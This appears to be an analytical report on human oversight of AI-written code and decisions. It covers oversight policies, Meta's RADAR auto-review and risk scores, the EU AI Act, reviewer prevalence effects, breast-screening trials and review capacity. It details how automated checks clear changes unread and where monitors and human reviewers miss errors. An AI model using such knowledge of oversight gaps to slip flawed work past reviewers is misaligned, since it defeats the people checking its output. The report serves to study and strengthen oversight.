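Governments have mostly responded by requiring a person somewhere in the process. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green found that most of the evidence was against all three approaches. Police officers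 in London who oversaw a live facial recognition system judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overruled algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant, which raised detention rates. Explaining the algorithm's output to people did not improve their decisions and sometimes made them trust wrong advice more. However, one study found that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

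Green also argued that an ineffective overseer can be worse than none. An agency can justify adopting a poor algorithm by saying that a person checks it, and then blame that person when the algorithm fails. After a false facial recognition match led to a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators. Green proposed requiring agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before they use an algorithm.

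Most of Green's cases involve predictions about people, and all of them predate current AI models. Code review should go better, because a reviewer can run the program, whereas a judge cannot find out whether a detained defendant would have reoffended. Green's demand for evidence still applies to code review, since a person's approval of a change means little until someone has measured how many errors that person catches.

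### Routing by harm and routing by confidence

To route work by harm, a team needs a way to judge how much harm a mistake could do before anyone knows whether there is one. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) offers a scheme for banks and other regulated firms that sorts coding tasks by four properties: whether a regulator requires human involvement in the function, how close the code is to customers, whether the firm can undo the change, and whether personal data is involved. For a change to the threshold for approving credit, a person approves the plan before the agent writes any code and authorises the release afterwards. For an update to the transfer screen of a banking app, the agent builds and tests the change by itself and a person approves the release. A new field in an internal log is released without anyone reading the code, and the firm monitors the result.

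The nightly deletion job permanently erases personal data, so a scheme like this ought to send it to a person. But Kang's published algorithm checks reversibility and personal data only for code that supports customer-facing systems indirectly. If someone labels the job "internal", the algorithm clears it unless the job is linked to a function that the regulator reserves for people or the algorithm has low confidence in its information. A team that adopts the scheme should add a rule that a person must always read irreversible changes to customer data.

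Kang also lets a type of task move to a lighter tier after 20 clean deployments in a row, if few were rejected and the compliance department agrees. Twenty is too few to show that serious errors are rare. If one deployment in 20 had a serious error, 20 in a row would still be clean 36% of the time. Kang, who works for a cloud consultancy, estimates that the scheme would preserve 84–97% of the speed of AI coding, but the estimate comes from a model rather than a trial at a firm.

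The simplest way to route work by confidence is to have the AI rate its confidence in each answer and send people everything below a cut-off. Machine-learning researchers have a more ambitious version called learning to defer, in which the system also learns from past decisions which cases people tend to get right. It hands over a case only if it predicts that a person would do enough better to justify the time it takes. It may therefore keep a case it is likely to get wrong if a person is even more likely to get it wrong. This would be useful in code review, where people and agents tend to miss the same bugs. But the system needs past cases with the AI's answer, a person's answer and the correct answer, and few teams have many such cases involving serious errors.

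In a Google DeepMind study of human and AI raters, routing work by the AI's confidence beat relying on either alone. The ratings must be calibrated for this to work, so that about 95% of the changes the AI rates as 95% likely to be sound are sound. A checker may be calibrated on average and still overrate one kind of change. The deletion job matched its description and passed its tests, so a checker would probably rate it as likely to be sound. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to dropped requirements, which made up half of the known errors that the invented team's checker missed. Routing by potential harm would send reviewers the most dangerous of these errors, along with many sound changes. A team can also combine the two rules, as Meta has done.

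### How Meta clears changes without a reader

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, or "Risk Aware Diff Auto Review", a system that approves and merges some changes without a human reviewer. ("Diff" is Meta's word for a change.) In one year, the average change by a person doubled in size and the number of changes per developer grew by 51%, mostly because of AI agents. Reviewers were getting to a smaller share of changes within 24 hours.

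RADAR first identifies who or what wrote the change, because this determines which later checks apply. The table gives the usual settings, which each organisation within Meta can adjust.

| Source of the change | Track record needed | Risk-score limit | AI review of each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that applies a fixed transformation | None, but people approve the program once | None | No |
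| Program that uses a language model to write each edit | None | P20 | Yes |
| AI agent following a saved prompt | 60 days | P20, or P50 with a strong record | Yes |
| Person in an eligible role, with an on-call team | None | P5 | Yes |

Each saved prompt, which Meta calls a runbook, covers one kind of task, such as removing unused code. A runbook qualifies if its changes caused no production incidents in the past 60 days, people rarely reverted or rejected them, and there were enough of them to judge. The number of changes matters because even after 300 without an incident, the true incident rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Meta also limits how many changes each runbook can merge per day, with caps from 10 to 2,000, and permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that touch sensitive areas.

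RADAR then sends open-source code, code subject to financial-reporting controls and changes that need additional reviews to people, whatever their risk score. For changes written by people, it also does this when they involve certain files or phrases.

The risk score, called the Diff Risk Score, estimates how likely a change is to cause a production incident. Meta trained a version of its Llama language model on past changes labelled as risky or not, and the score comes from the probability that the model assigns to the "risky" label. Meta has also used the score to relax code freezes, the sensitive periods when teams normally stop releasing changes. Meta let through more than 10,000 lower-risk changes during one of these periods in 2024.

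RADAR ranks changes by their risk score. A limit of P5 admits only the 5% of changes with the lowest risk, P20 the lowest 20% and P50 the lowest half. An AI agent with a strong record therefore gets a much looser limit than a person does, because a runbook repeats one narrow task and has a record on it, while a person's next change could be almost anything. One organisation within Meta has set the limit for automated changes so loosely that the score hardly filters them, and relies on the AI review instead.

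In the AI review, a language model reads the change and looks for signs of safety and risk. Signs of safety include added tests, formatting, logging and the removal of unused code. Signs of risk include a likely bug, a security weakness and a large structural change. The model approves the change only if every part falls into a safe category and it rates its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. Any sign of risk sends the change to a person. Adams and colleagues do not report how often changes rated 8 or above are faulty, so the cut-off is hard to judge from outside. The model could approve an error like the missing legal hold, because without information about why a condition exists, it may classify the condition's removal as cleanup.

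The change must also pass deterministic checks, such as builds and tests, which do not depend on a model's judgement. An approved change from an automated source then waits for a set period in which a person can still reject it. When a person wrote the change and it passes these stages, the author can merge it immediately and have a colleague read it afterwards. If it also meets stricter criteria, nobody has to read it.

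### Why RADAR's record does not show that automated review is safer

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. According to Adams and colleagues, the changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR selected changes with low risk scores, good track records and harmless-looking content, and left the difficult ones to people. The changes it selected would have had a lower incident rate even if its reviews had added nothing.

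Selection alone can produce very large differences in incident rates. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would cause incidents at six times the average rate and the rest at 0.44 times, a gap of more than 13 to 1 even if both groups received identical reviews. RADAR also selects on several other grounds, so a gap of 50 to 1 is not surprising.

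Other details make the comparison harder to interpret. The paper calculates both rates over all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 it did not merge, so they are not rates for unread changes alone. Meta relaxed one risk limit from P25 to P50, and the paper reports that safety did not suffer, but it gives no separate rates for before and after. It also reports a 35% fall in median review time, which is possible, and a fall of "over 330%" in the median time to close a change, which is impossible because a time cannot fall by more than 100%.

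A footnote gives more relevant evidence. Domain experts examined every incident and deemed none "to have been detected by a human reviewer", which seems to mean that a reviewer would not have caught them. If so, clearing those changes automatically did no extra harm. But the experts judged this in hindsight, and the paper does not explain how they did so. A better test would randomly assign changes that qualify for RADAR to automated or human review. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes at random.

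A team deciding whether to let a class of changes skip human review needs to know how often those changes cause harm that a human reviewer would have prevented. It doesn't need to know who reviews better. A very low incident rate suggests that such harm is rare, whether the rate results from careful automated review or careful selection of the changes. Adams and colleagues publish only ratios, which aren't enough to calculate Meta's actual rate.

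The paper offers even less evidence on knowledge transfer, which is what colleagues learn by reading each other's code. Adams and colleagues write that their network analysis found the trade-off between speed and knowledge "currently favorable" because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people typically review. They add that this may change as RADAR covers more, but they do not publish the analysis. Their explanation is plausible for the removal of unused code, which would teach a colleague little. It is less convincing for the functional changes that RADAR can also approve, and another company could not use it to estimate what its own reviewers would lose.

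### Extra readers for the riskiest changes

Meta also uses the Diff Risk Score to give the riskiest changes more human attention. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, describes a five-week randomised trial of this on 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5%. About half went through the normal process. For the other half, software assigned an additional reviewer, chosen for recent work on the same files and with the same programmer. Programmers in this group were expected to get an expert reviewer's approval or add a plan for undoing the change safely. Those who tried to merge without doing either saw a warning and had to give a reason to continue.

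With the extra reviewer, authors abandoned 13% more changes, and 9.56% more changes ended below the high-risk threshold. Reviewers wrote 6% more comments, and the time from publishing a change to closing it rose by only 0.45%. Changes were randomly assigned to the new procedure, so the procedure very probably caused these differences. We can't be as confident about what caused RADAR's incident rate.

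But the trial did not measure incidents. A lower risk score is only a model's prediction, and authors had an incentive to lower it because a change below the threshold no longer needed the extra approval. Reviewers spent less than 1% more time actively reading, so they may not have read much more deeply. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the additional reviewer from that of the warning.

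Paraspatki and colleagues ran a second trial, with 5,372 changes from the riskiest 2.5%, to compare two ways of choosing the additional reviewer. The new method gave more weight to substantial, recent involvement with the code and its author. The reviewers it chose wrote about 10% more comments and accepted about 8% more changes, but the final risk scores did not clearly differ.

The invented team could copy this procedure, but a second reading of the riskiest 5% of its changes would take 25 hours a week. First readings already use all 200 hours, so to free up that time the team would have to clear another 50 changes without a person reading them.

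### What the law requires of human overseers

In some fields, the law limits what an organisation may clear without human involvement. Kang built the three-tier scheme around the Bank of Thailand's 2025 AI policy, which requires human participation or oversight when banks use AI for strategic functions such as approving credit or opening accounts.

The European Union's AI Act covers far more fields but is less specific about what people must do. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated aid's wrong advice or to miss what it does not flag. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign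 oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor how the system performs.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act because the technical standards and national bodies that companies need in order to comply were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* describes the core requirements as unchanged. The high-risk rules usually would not cover an AI checker for ordinary business software, but they would cover an AI system that a ministry uses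 to decide benefit claims.

Even where the Act applies, it leaves most of the division of work to the organisation. Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do, but not how many outputs they should read or what share of errors they should catch. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such frameworks barely address whether people can realistically meet these demands at each decision. Standards may eventually add detail, but by October 2026 European standards bodies had published only one of those the Act relies on, and it covers quality management. An organisation that gives a trained reviewer full authority and 12 minutes per item cannot tell from the Act whether that counts as the necessary support.

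### When to clear a class of changes

Where the law allows a choice, an organisation can compare costs. It should take one class of changes at a time, and the class has to be recognisable before anyone reads the change, for example "edits to internal reports". Clearing the class costs less than reading it if

p × d × L < c

where p is the share of changes in the class that contain a serious error, d is the share of those errors that a reviewer would find, L is the average loss when such an error gets through, and c is the cost of reading one change. The left side is the loss that reading one change prevents on average. L and c have to be in the same unit, and hours of reviewer time will do.

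For the invented team, suppose that reviewers find half of the serious errors in the changes they read:

| | The 600 changes to clear | The other 400 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with a serious error | 2 | 18 |
| Hours needed to read them all | 300 | 200 |
| Serious errors that reviewers would catch | 1 | 9 |
| Hours of reading per error caught | 300 | 22 |

The last row gives the break-even loss. If a serious error harms the company as much as losing 100 hours of reviewer time, reading the 400 changes is worthwhile and reading the 600 is not. If the harm equals 1,000 hours, reading both groups is worthwhile, and the team has a good argument for hiring more reviewers. Until it hires them, reviewers should still spend their available hours on the 400, where they catch far more errors. Removing the 600 from the queue also raises its error rate from 2% to 4.5%, which may affect how well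 reviewers detect errors, so d may not stay at one half.

The result depends heavily on p, which a team can easily get wrong. The team learns about errors in cleared changes only from incidents or from someone later reading a random sample closely. If the figure of two errors came from a thorough check of a single week, the long-run average could plausibly be as high as seven a week. The break-even loss for the 600 changes would then drop from 300 hours to 86. Errors may also be concentrated in a subgroup. If both errors were among 50 changes that affected how long the company keeps data, the team should take those 50 out of the class and read them, because their break-even loss is only 25 hours. Learning to defer extends this subdivision to individual changes by estimating p for each one, so it depends on how good those estimates are.

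The team should estimate L as carefully as p. If one error in a class could permanently destroy records, the team should base L for that class on the worst plausible case rather than the average loss. It should also consider the practice and knowledge that reviewers gain from reading, which the inequality leaves out.

The worse reviewers are at finding an error, the smaller the left side of the inequality becomes, and the stronger the case for clearing looks. But the inequality compares only reading with clearing, and both may be unacceptable. If reviewers would catch almost none of the errors in a class and each one would do serious harm, the organisation needs a different safeguard. Green similarly concluded that if a government agency doesn't trust an algorithm without frequent human corrections, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. The invented team could more easily reduce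 the harm from the error by having the deletion job mark expired accounts as deleted and erase them only 30 days later. That would give someone time to notice that an account under legal hold had disappeared.

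## Plan for rare errors and limited reviewer time

When the invented team routes 400 of its 1,000 weekly changes to reviewers, those 400 contain 18 serious errors, an error rate of 4.5%. The team could instead use its AI checker for pre-correction, in which AI finds and fixes errors before a person sees the change. The checker detected 80% of the errors in the team's own test, but that test included only errors that somebody had noticed. If the true detection rate is 72%, about what the best agent achieved on CRBugBench, and an agent repairs everything the checker finds, an average of 5.6 serious errors remain among the 1,000 changes. That is an error rate of 0.56%, about an eighth of the rate in the routed queue.

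Both methods leave reviewers with harder work, because routing removes the simple changes and pre-correction removes the errors that are easiest to find. CRBugBench suggests that bugs agents miss tend to be hard for people to find too. But only pre-correction makes errors rarer. A reviewer who reads 40 changes a week would encounter nearly two serious errors a week in the routed queue, and one every four or five weeks in the pre-corrected queue.

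Pre-correction still helps users, because even if nobody read anything, it would cut the serious errors that get through each week from 20 to 5.6. But human reading may then add very little.

### How rarity changes a reviewer's threshold

Signal detection theory, which also supplies d′, shows why. Every change looks more or less suspicious to a reviewer. Faulty changes tend to look more suspicious than sound ones, but the two groups overlap, so the reviewer needs a threshold for objecting. The threshold with the lowest total cost of misses and false alarms is given by

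ln β = ln((1 − p)/p) − ln(cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm)

where p is the error rate of the queue. β is a likelihood ratio. If β is 9, the reviewer should object only to a change that looks at least nine times as typical of faulty changes as of sound ones. Rarer errors raise β, and costlier misses lower it. The detection rate then follows from

detection rate = Φ(d′/2 − ln β/d′)

where Φ reverses the z used earlier and turns a position on the normal curve back into a share. For the false-alarm rate, the first term becomes −d′/2.

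Suppose the reviewers' d′ is 2 and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Then ln β is 3.06 − 3.00 = 0.06 in the routed queue and 5.18 − 3.00 = 2.18 in the pre-corrected queue.

| | Routed queue | Pre-corrected queue |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 4.5% | 0.56% |
| ln β | 0.06 | 2.18 |
| Detection rate | 83% | 46% |
| False-alarm rate | 15% | 1.8% |

The reviewers are equally skilled in both columns, and they aren't careless in the second. If they kept objecting as readily as before, they would reject 15% of the sound changes to catch errors that occur in one change out of 180. To justify that, they would have to treat a miss as 167 times as bad as a false alarm. An organisation that wants a high detection rate for very rare errors should therefore tell reviewers that it accepts many false alarms. The table may overstate the detection rate after pre-correction, since the remaining errors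 are harder to recognise. With a d′ of 1.5, the rate would be 24%.

The reviewers also have time to read only 400 of the pre-corrected changes. If they pick these at random, they will see 2.2 serious errors and catch one, so 200 hours of work reduces the errors reaching users from 5.6 to 4.6 a week. In the routed queue they would catch 15 of 18, and five would reach users, made up of the three they missed and the two in the cleared changes. About as many errors reach users either way, but the reviewers contribute almost nothing in the pre-corrected queue.

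### Experiments on rare targets

The formula describes an ideal reviewer who knows the error rate and weighs the consequences exactly. Real people seem to shift in the same direction. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search images for a target. When they lowered the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

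*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening, reports that detection and false-alarm rates both fall as targets become rarer, as the formula predicts. Searchers also look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there. They therefore miss some targets because they search less, not only because their threshold for reporting a target changes. A code reviewer might similarly open fewer files when errors are rare.

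Experts at work also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, and missed 12%. The session differed from daily work in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

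The rarity of each kind of target matters as well as the overall rate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Reviewers who see plenty of logic errors might therefore still miss a rare error, such as a dropped legal requirement.

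The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including pairing searchers and forcing them to respond more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and that this also raised false alarms. When other researchers let people correct their last response, people caught many of their misses, which suggests that they had answered too fast. This is encouraging for review, where a person can usually withdraw an approval before the change merges. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a 2026 study, still describes the effect as particularly stubborn.

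More reviewers may not solve the problem either. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them, even though the experimenters had told them the proportion. Taking the majority view of seven students raised the miss rate. If each person is more likely to miss an error than to find it, a majority is even more likely to miss it. When two people review a change, either should therefore be able to block it. If each independently found 49% of errors, together they would find 74%. The true figure would be lower, because people tend to miss the same errors.

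In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues kept cancerous cells at 20% of the images to be labelled. When they raised the share of cancerous cells from 20% to 50% among the images that came with feedback, labellers missed fewer of them. Planting errors in a review queue could reduce misses in the same way. Asking labellers for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses, and a review form could easily include that question.

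### Watching a system that rarely fails

Mackworth's vigilance experiments, the source of Bainbridge's half-hour limit, used a different task. People watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps for two hours and reported occasional double steps. They detected fewer after the first half hour. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets present in either 10% or 50% of images, and attributed most misses of the rare targets to wandering attention.

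Bainbridge also wrote that operators will not monitor an automatic system effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this in 1993 with a flight simulation. Volunteers steered and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes failed to correct a fault. The volunteers noticed about a third of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when it kept switching between high and low. Volunteers who had only the gauges to watch did much better even with constant reliability, so competing tasks seem to be part of the cause. Most code reviewers have competing tasks, including their own development work.

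*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar drift in code review. The study followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of changes written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience with such changes, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The median change did not get smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period. Approval rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with calendar time, which suggests that the cause was not simply better agents. But the researchers did not count missed errors, and some reviewers may have learned, correctly, that these agents' changes were usually sound.

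### How far this applies to code and text

The most useful experiment would put the same faulty code changes or documents into queues with different error rates and count how many of them reviewers miss in each. Nobody appears to have run it. The 2026 experiments on rarity used images, and the 2026 study of code review did not measure rarity, so whether the prevalence effect carries over to code and documents is a matter of judgement.

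The vigilance results apply least to review work. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use signals that appear briefly, whereas a medical image stays in view until the reader moves on. Code and documents also stay in view.

Visual search is closer to review because the searcher decides when to stop. But someone looking for a knife in a suitcase will usually recognise it once they look straight at it. A reviewer can look straight at the new deletion job and see nothing wrong, because the error is a missing rule. How much rarity increases misses also seems to depend on the difficulty of the task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, and suggested that its task may have been too easy. The errors left after pre-correction are unlikely to be easy to find.

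Reviewers also look for many things at once, and ordinary bugs are common. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research in which 54% of code reviews at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, missed bugs in the changes they approved. Reviewers who often find small bugs might stay more alert than baggage screeners who rarely find anything, but the baggage game suggests that common targets do little to help people find rare ones.

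A team can reasonably expect reviewers to miss a larger share of serious errors as those errors become rarer. It has to measure its own miss rate rather than expect the 30% from Wolfe's experiment or the rates in the table above, which come from assumed values of d′ and cost.

### Routing in breast screening

The best evidence that routing can help human readers comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination. In the other group, an AI system first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total.

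The radiologists could see the scores, and the researchers wanted the scores to influence them through the prevalence effect. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, call this a "beneficial bias". Radiologists should be less likely to raise false alarms in the low-risk group because they know cancer is rare there, and less likely to miss cancer in the high-risk group because they know it is more common.

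Radiologists using AI found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the control group, with almost the same number of false positives (772 and 765). Hernström and colleagues also report 44.2% fewer readings with AI. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, which correspond to errors that escape review.

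Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This showed that the AI-supported method was not more than 20% worse, the limit set in advance, but not that it prevented interval cancers. The detection rate was clearly higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8%, while the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. By the usual formula, d′ was about 3.0 with AI and 2.8 without, so the radiologists and the AI together separated cancers from healthy tissue better rather than just raising more alarms.

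The trial can't show how much of this came from routing, because the AI also marked suspicious areas in the images. MASAI supports giving the riskiest items more human attention and telling reviewers which risk group each item is in. It does not support clearing items unread, as Meta does with RADAR, because a radiologist still read every examination. Radiologists also made the final decision, and recalled only 38.9% of the women in the top 1.2% by risk.

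The invented team can combine the two methods by letting AI fix the errors it finds, then assigning people to the changes most likely to contain errors it misses. In testing, half of the errors its checker missed were dropped or unstated requirements. Suppose that 100 changes a week remove or rewrite existing behaviour, and that they contain half of the 5.6 errors left after pre-correction. Their error rate is then 2.8%, and with the same d′ and costs as before, reviewers would catch 77% of those errors. That is about two serious errors a week for 50 hours of reading, compared with one for 200 hours spent on randomly chosen changes. The gain depends on how well the team can identify such changes. The old risk signals may work less well after pre-correction, because AI has already fixed many of the errors they helped locate.

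### What happens when reviewers run out of time

If a team does not plan for limited review time, its reviewers may approve more and examine less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the target in the tenth month. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

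| Share of pull requests with | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer still wrote around three reviews with comments a month, while the number of approvals without comments roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review, and they approved most of the extra work without comment. But the study did not record reading time, so some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading.

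The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that such measures miss defects and incidents. The measures are especially weak for rare errors. If the invented team missed ten serious errors a week instead of five, its revert rate would rise by at most half a percentage point, which could easily go unnoticed.

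Human review is less consistent in open-source AI projects. Bodkin and colleagues found that people continued to review about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use. The median gap in review rates between these and AI-written changes was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared when the researchers weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. People reviewed less than 30% of changes from the heaviest users of automation.

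### How much checking is worth the time

Less checking can be the right response to better AI, provided that reviewers know the actual error rate. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a person who checks an AI draft. If the draft contains an error, the chance of having found it rises quickly in the first minutes and then levels off. Let κ be the average time needed to find an error, R the time to repair it, and c the time it costs later if it escapes. Checking pays only if the share of drafts with an error, q, is greater than

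q† = κ/(c − R)

and the best checking time is then κ × ln(q/q†). In Lijo's example κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so q† is 0.85%.

With those values, a change from the invented team's routed queue is worth about 8 minutes of checking, and one from the pre-corrected queue is worth none. If an escaped error loses the team 6,000 minutes (100 hours), those times rise to about 20 and 9.5 minutes. So changes that could destroy customer data may be worth reading carefully even when errors are very rare.

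The model also implies that a better AI drafter makes work faster but not more accurate until its error rate falls below q†. Above q†, a reviewer who checks for the optimal length of time spends less time on better drafts, so the same share of errors gets through. Making errors quicker to find lowers q† and reduces the number that escape.

Underestimating the error rate, and so trusting too much, does more harm than overestimating it. In Lijo's example, a person who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes per draft but adds 33.5 minutes to the total loss, which includes later damage. Someone who believes errors are ten times more common than they are adds only about 7 minutes.

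Lijo tested the effect of stated error rates on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked short financial briefs with nine figures each, some of which contained one planted mistake. The prompt put the cost of looking up a line of a company's accounts at 3 minutes and the cost of an escaped error at ten hours. Checking everything therefore cost 27 minutes, and paid only if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of the briefs contained an error. (That this equals the error rate of the invented team's routed queue is a coincidence.)

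The reviewer mostly checked everything or nothing. When Lijo told it that 2% of briefs had an error, it checked nothing in three quarters of its reviews. At 5% it checked every line in 54% of reviews, and at 10% and above it checked every line in all of them. Lijo then told it the rate was 3% when it was actually 30%. It looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it was told the true rate. Telling it to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped. It corrected every mistake its lookups exposed, so all the failures came from lines it hadn't looked up.

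This result comes from one model following costs written into its prompt, and Lijo does not claim that people would behave the same way. It matters directly to teams that tell their AI checker how reliable the drafting agent is. They should state only error rates they have measured on the same kind of work, and update them when the drafting model changes.

### Limits on queue length, change size and session length

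A team can cap its review queue by dividing the available review hours by the time a proper reading takes. For the invented team, this gives 400 changes a week, or eight a day for each reviewer. If 450 need reading, the team can postpone 50, find more reviewers, or write a rule that lets another class of low-risk changes skip human review. Reviewers should not read faster to get through the extra changes. The main evidence comes from a company that He and colleagues studied, where detailed reviews stayed level while bare approvals doubled. They recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review and setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly. No trial has compared a capped queue with an uncapped one, so the team should watch whether comments and reading time per change fall as the queue grows.

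Changes need a size limit because AI-written ones tend to be large. In the same study, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Errors are also harder to find in larger changes, at least for agents. CRBugBench estimates that an agent finding 72% of the bugs in changes of average size would find about 60% in changes one standard deviation larger. These findings don't establish a universal maximum number of lines, so the invented team should return any change that a reviewer can't read properly in 30 minutes.

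The drafter should also have to supply the information the reviewer would otherwise have to reconstruct. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Respondents were willing to review AI-written changes that had a limited scope, a reason grounded in the project, evidence beyond the automatic tests, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility after the merge. These stated preferences do not show that such changes contain fewer errors. But a person responsible for the change who had to explain why the old deletion job skipped some accounts might have discovered the legal hold.

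Splitting large changes has two drawbacks. First, it distorts the error rate per change. If a developer splits a faulty change into five and only one contains the error, the rate drops to a fifth, even though the reviewer reads the same code. The team should therefore compare errors found per hour of reading, not per change. Second, a split can separate the removal of a rule from the code meant to replace it, so those two should stay in the same change.

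The evidence on session length is the weakest. Mackworth's half hour and the link between mind wandering and missed targets both come from laboratory tasks, and neither shows how long a person can read code or contracts well. The invented team could start cautiously, with a break after every two changes, or about an hour, and the 20 weekly hours spread evenly over five days. It can then check whether missed errors came disproportionately from changes read late in a session, and shorten the sessions if so.

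## Choose when reviewers see the AI's findings

When a reviewer opens the rewritten deletion job, the invented team's AI checker has already approved it. The team can show the AI's findings before the reviewer starts reading, display them beside the code, or hold them all back until the reviewer has recorded a judgement, which is called an unaided review. The team can also give the findings only to the author, who deals with them before asking for a review.

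| When the reviewer sees the findings | Errors found | Reviewer's time | Independence from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | Most of those the AI found, few others | Little or no saving | Low |
| Beside the code, while reading | Probably much the same | Little or no saving | Low, but better if the AI shows evidence and no verdict |
| After recording a judgement | The most, if people can find what the AI misses | Longest | High |
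| Not at all, because the author has dealt with them | Depends on the reviewer, since the easier errors are gone | Shortest | High, unless the reviewer relies on the AI's approval |

The evidence is stronger for some of these entries than for others. Few studies distinguish findings shown before reviewers read the code from findings shown beside it, because review tools usually attach AI comments to the lines from the start.

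### Starting from an AI review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment closest to everyday code review, which used GPT-4. In it, 29 developers reviewed small Java and Python programs in which the researchers had planted 48 quality issues. They completed 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. In the first, developers worked from scratch. In the second, they started with a review written by ChatGPT and could delete, reword or add comments. In the third, they started with a list of every planted issue, which the researchers had written and ChatGPT had reworded to look like the work of a perfect checker.

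| | From scratch | ChatGPT's review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported per review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence in the review, out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

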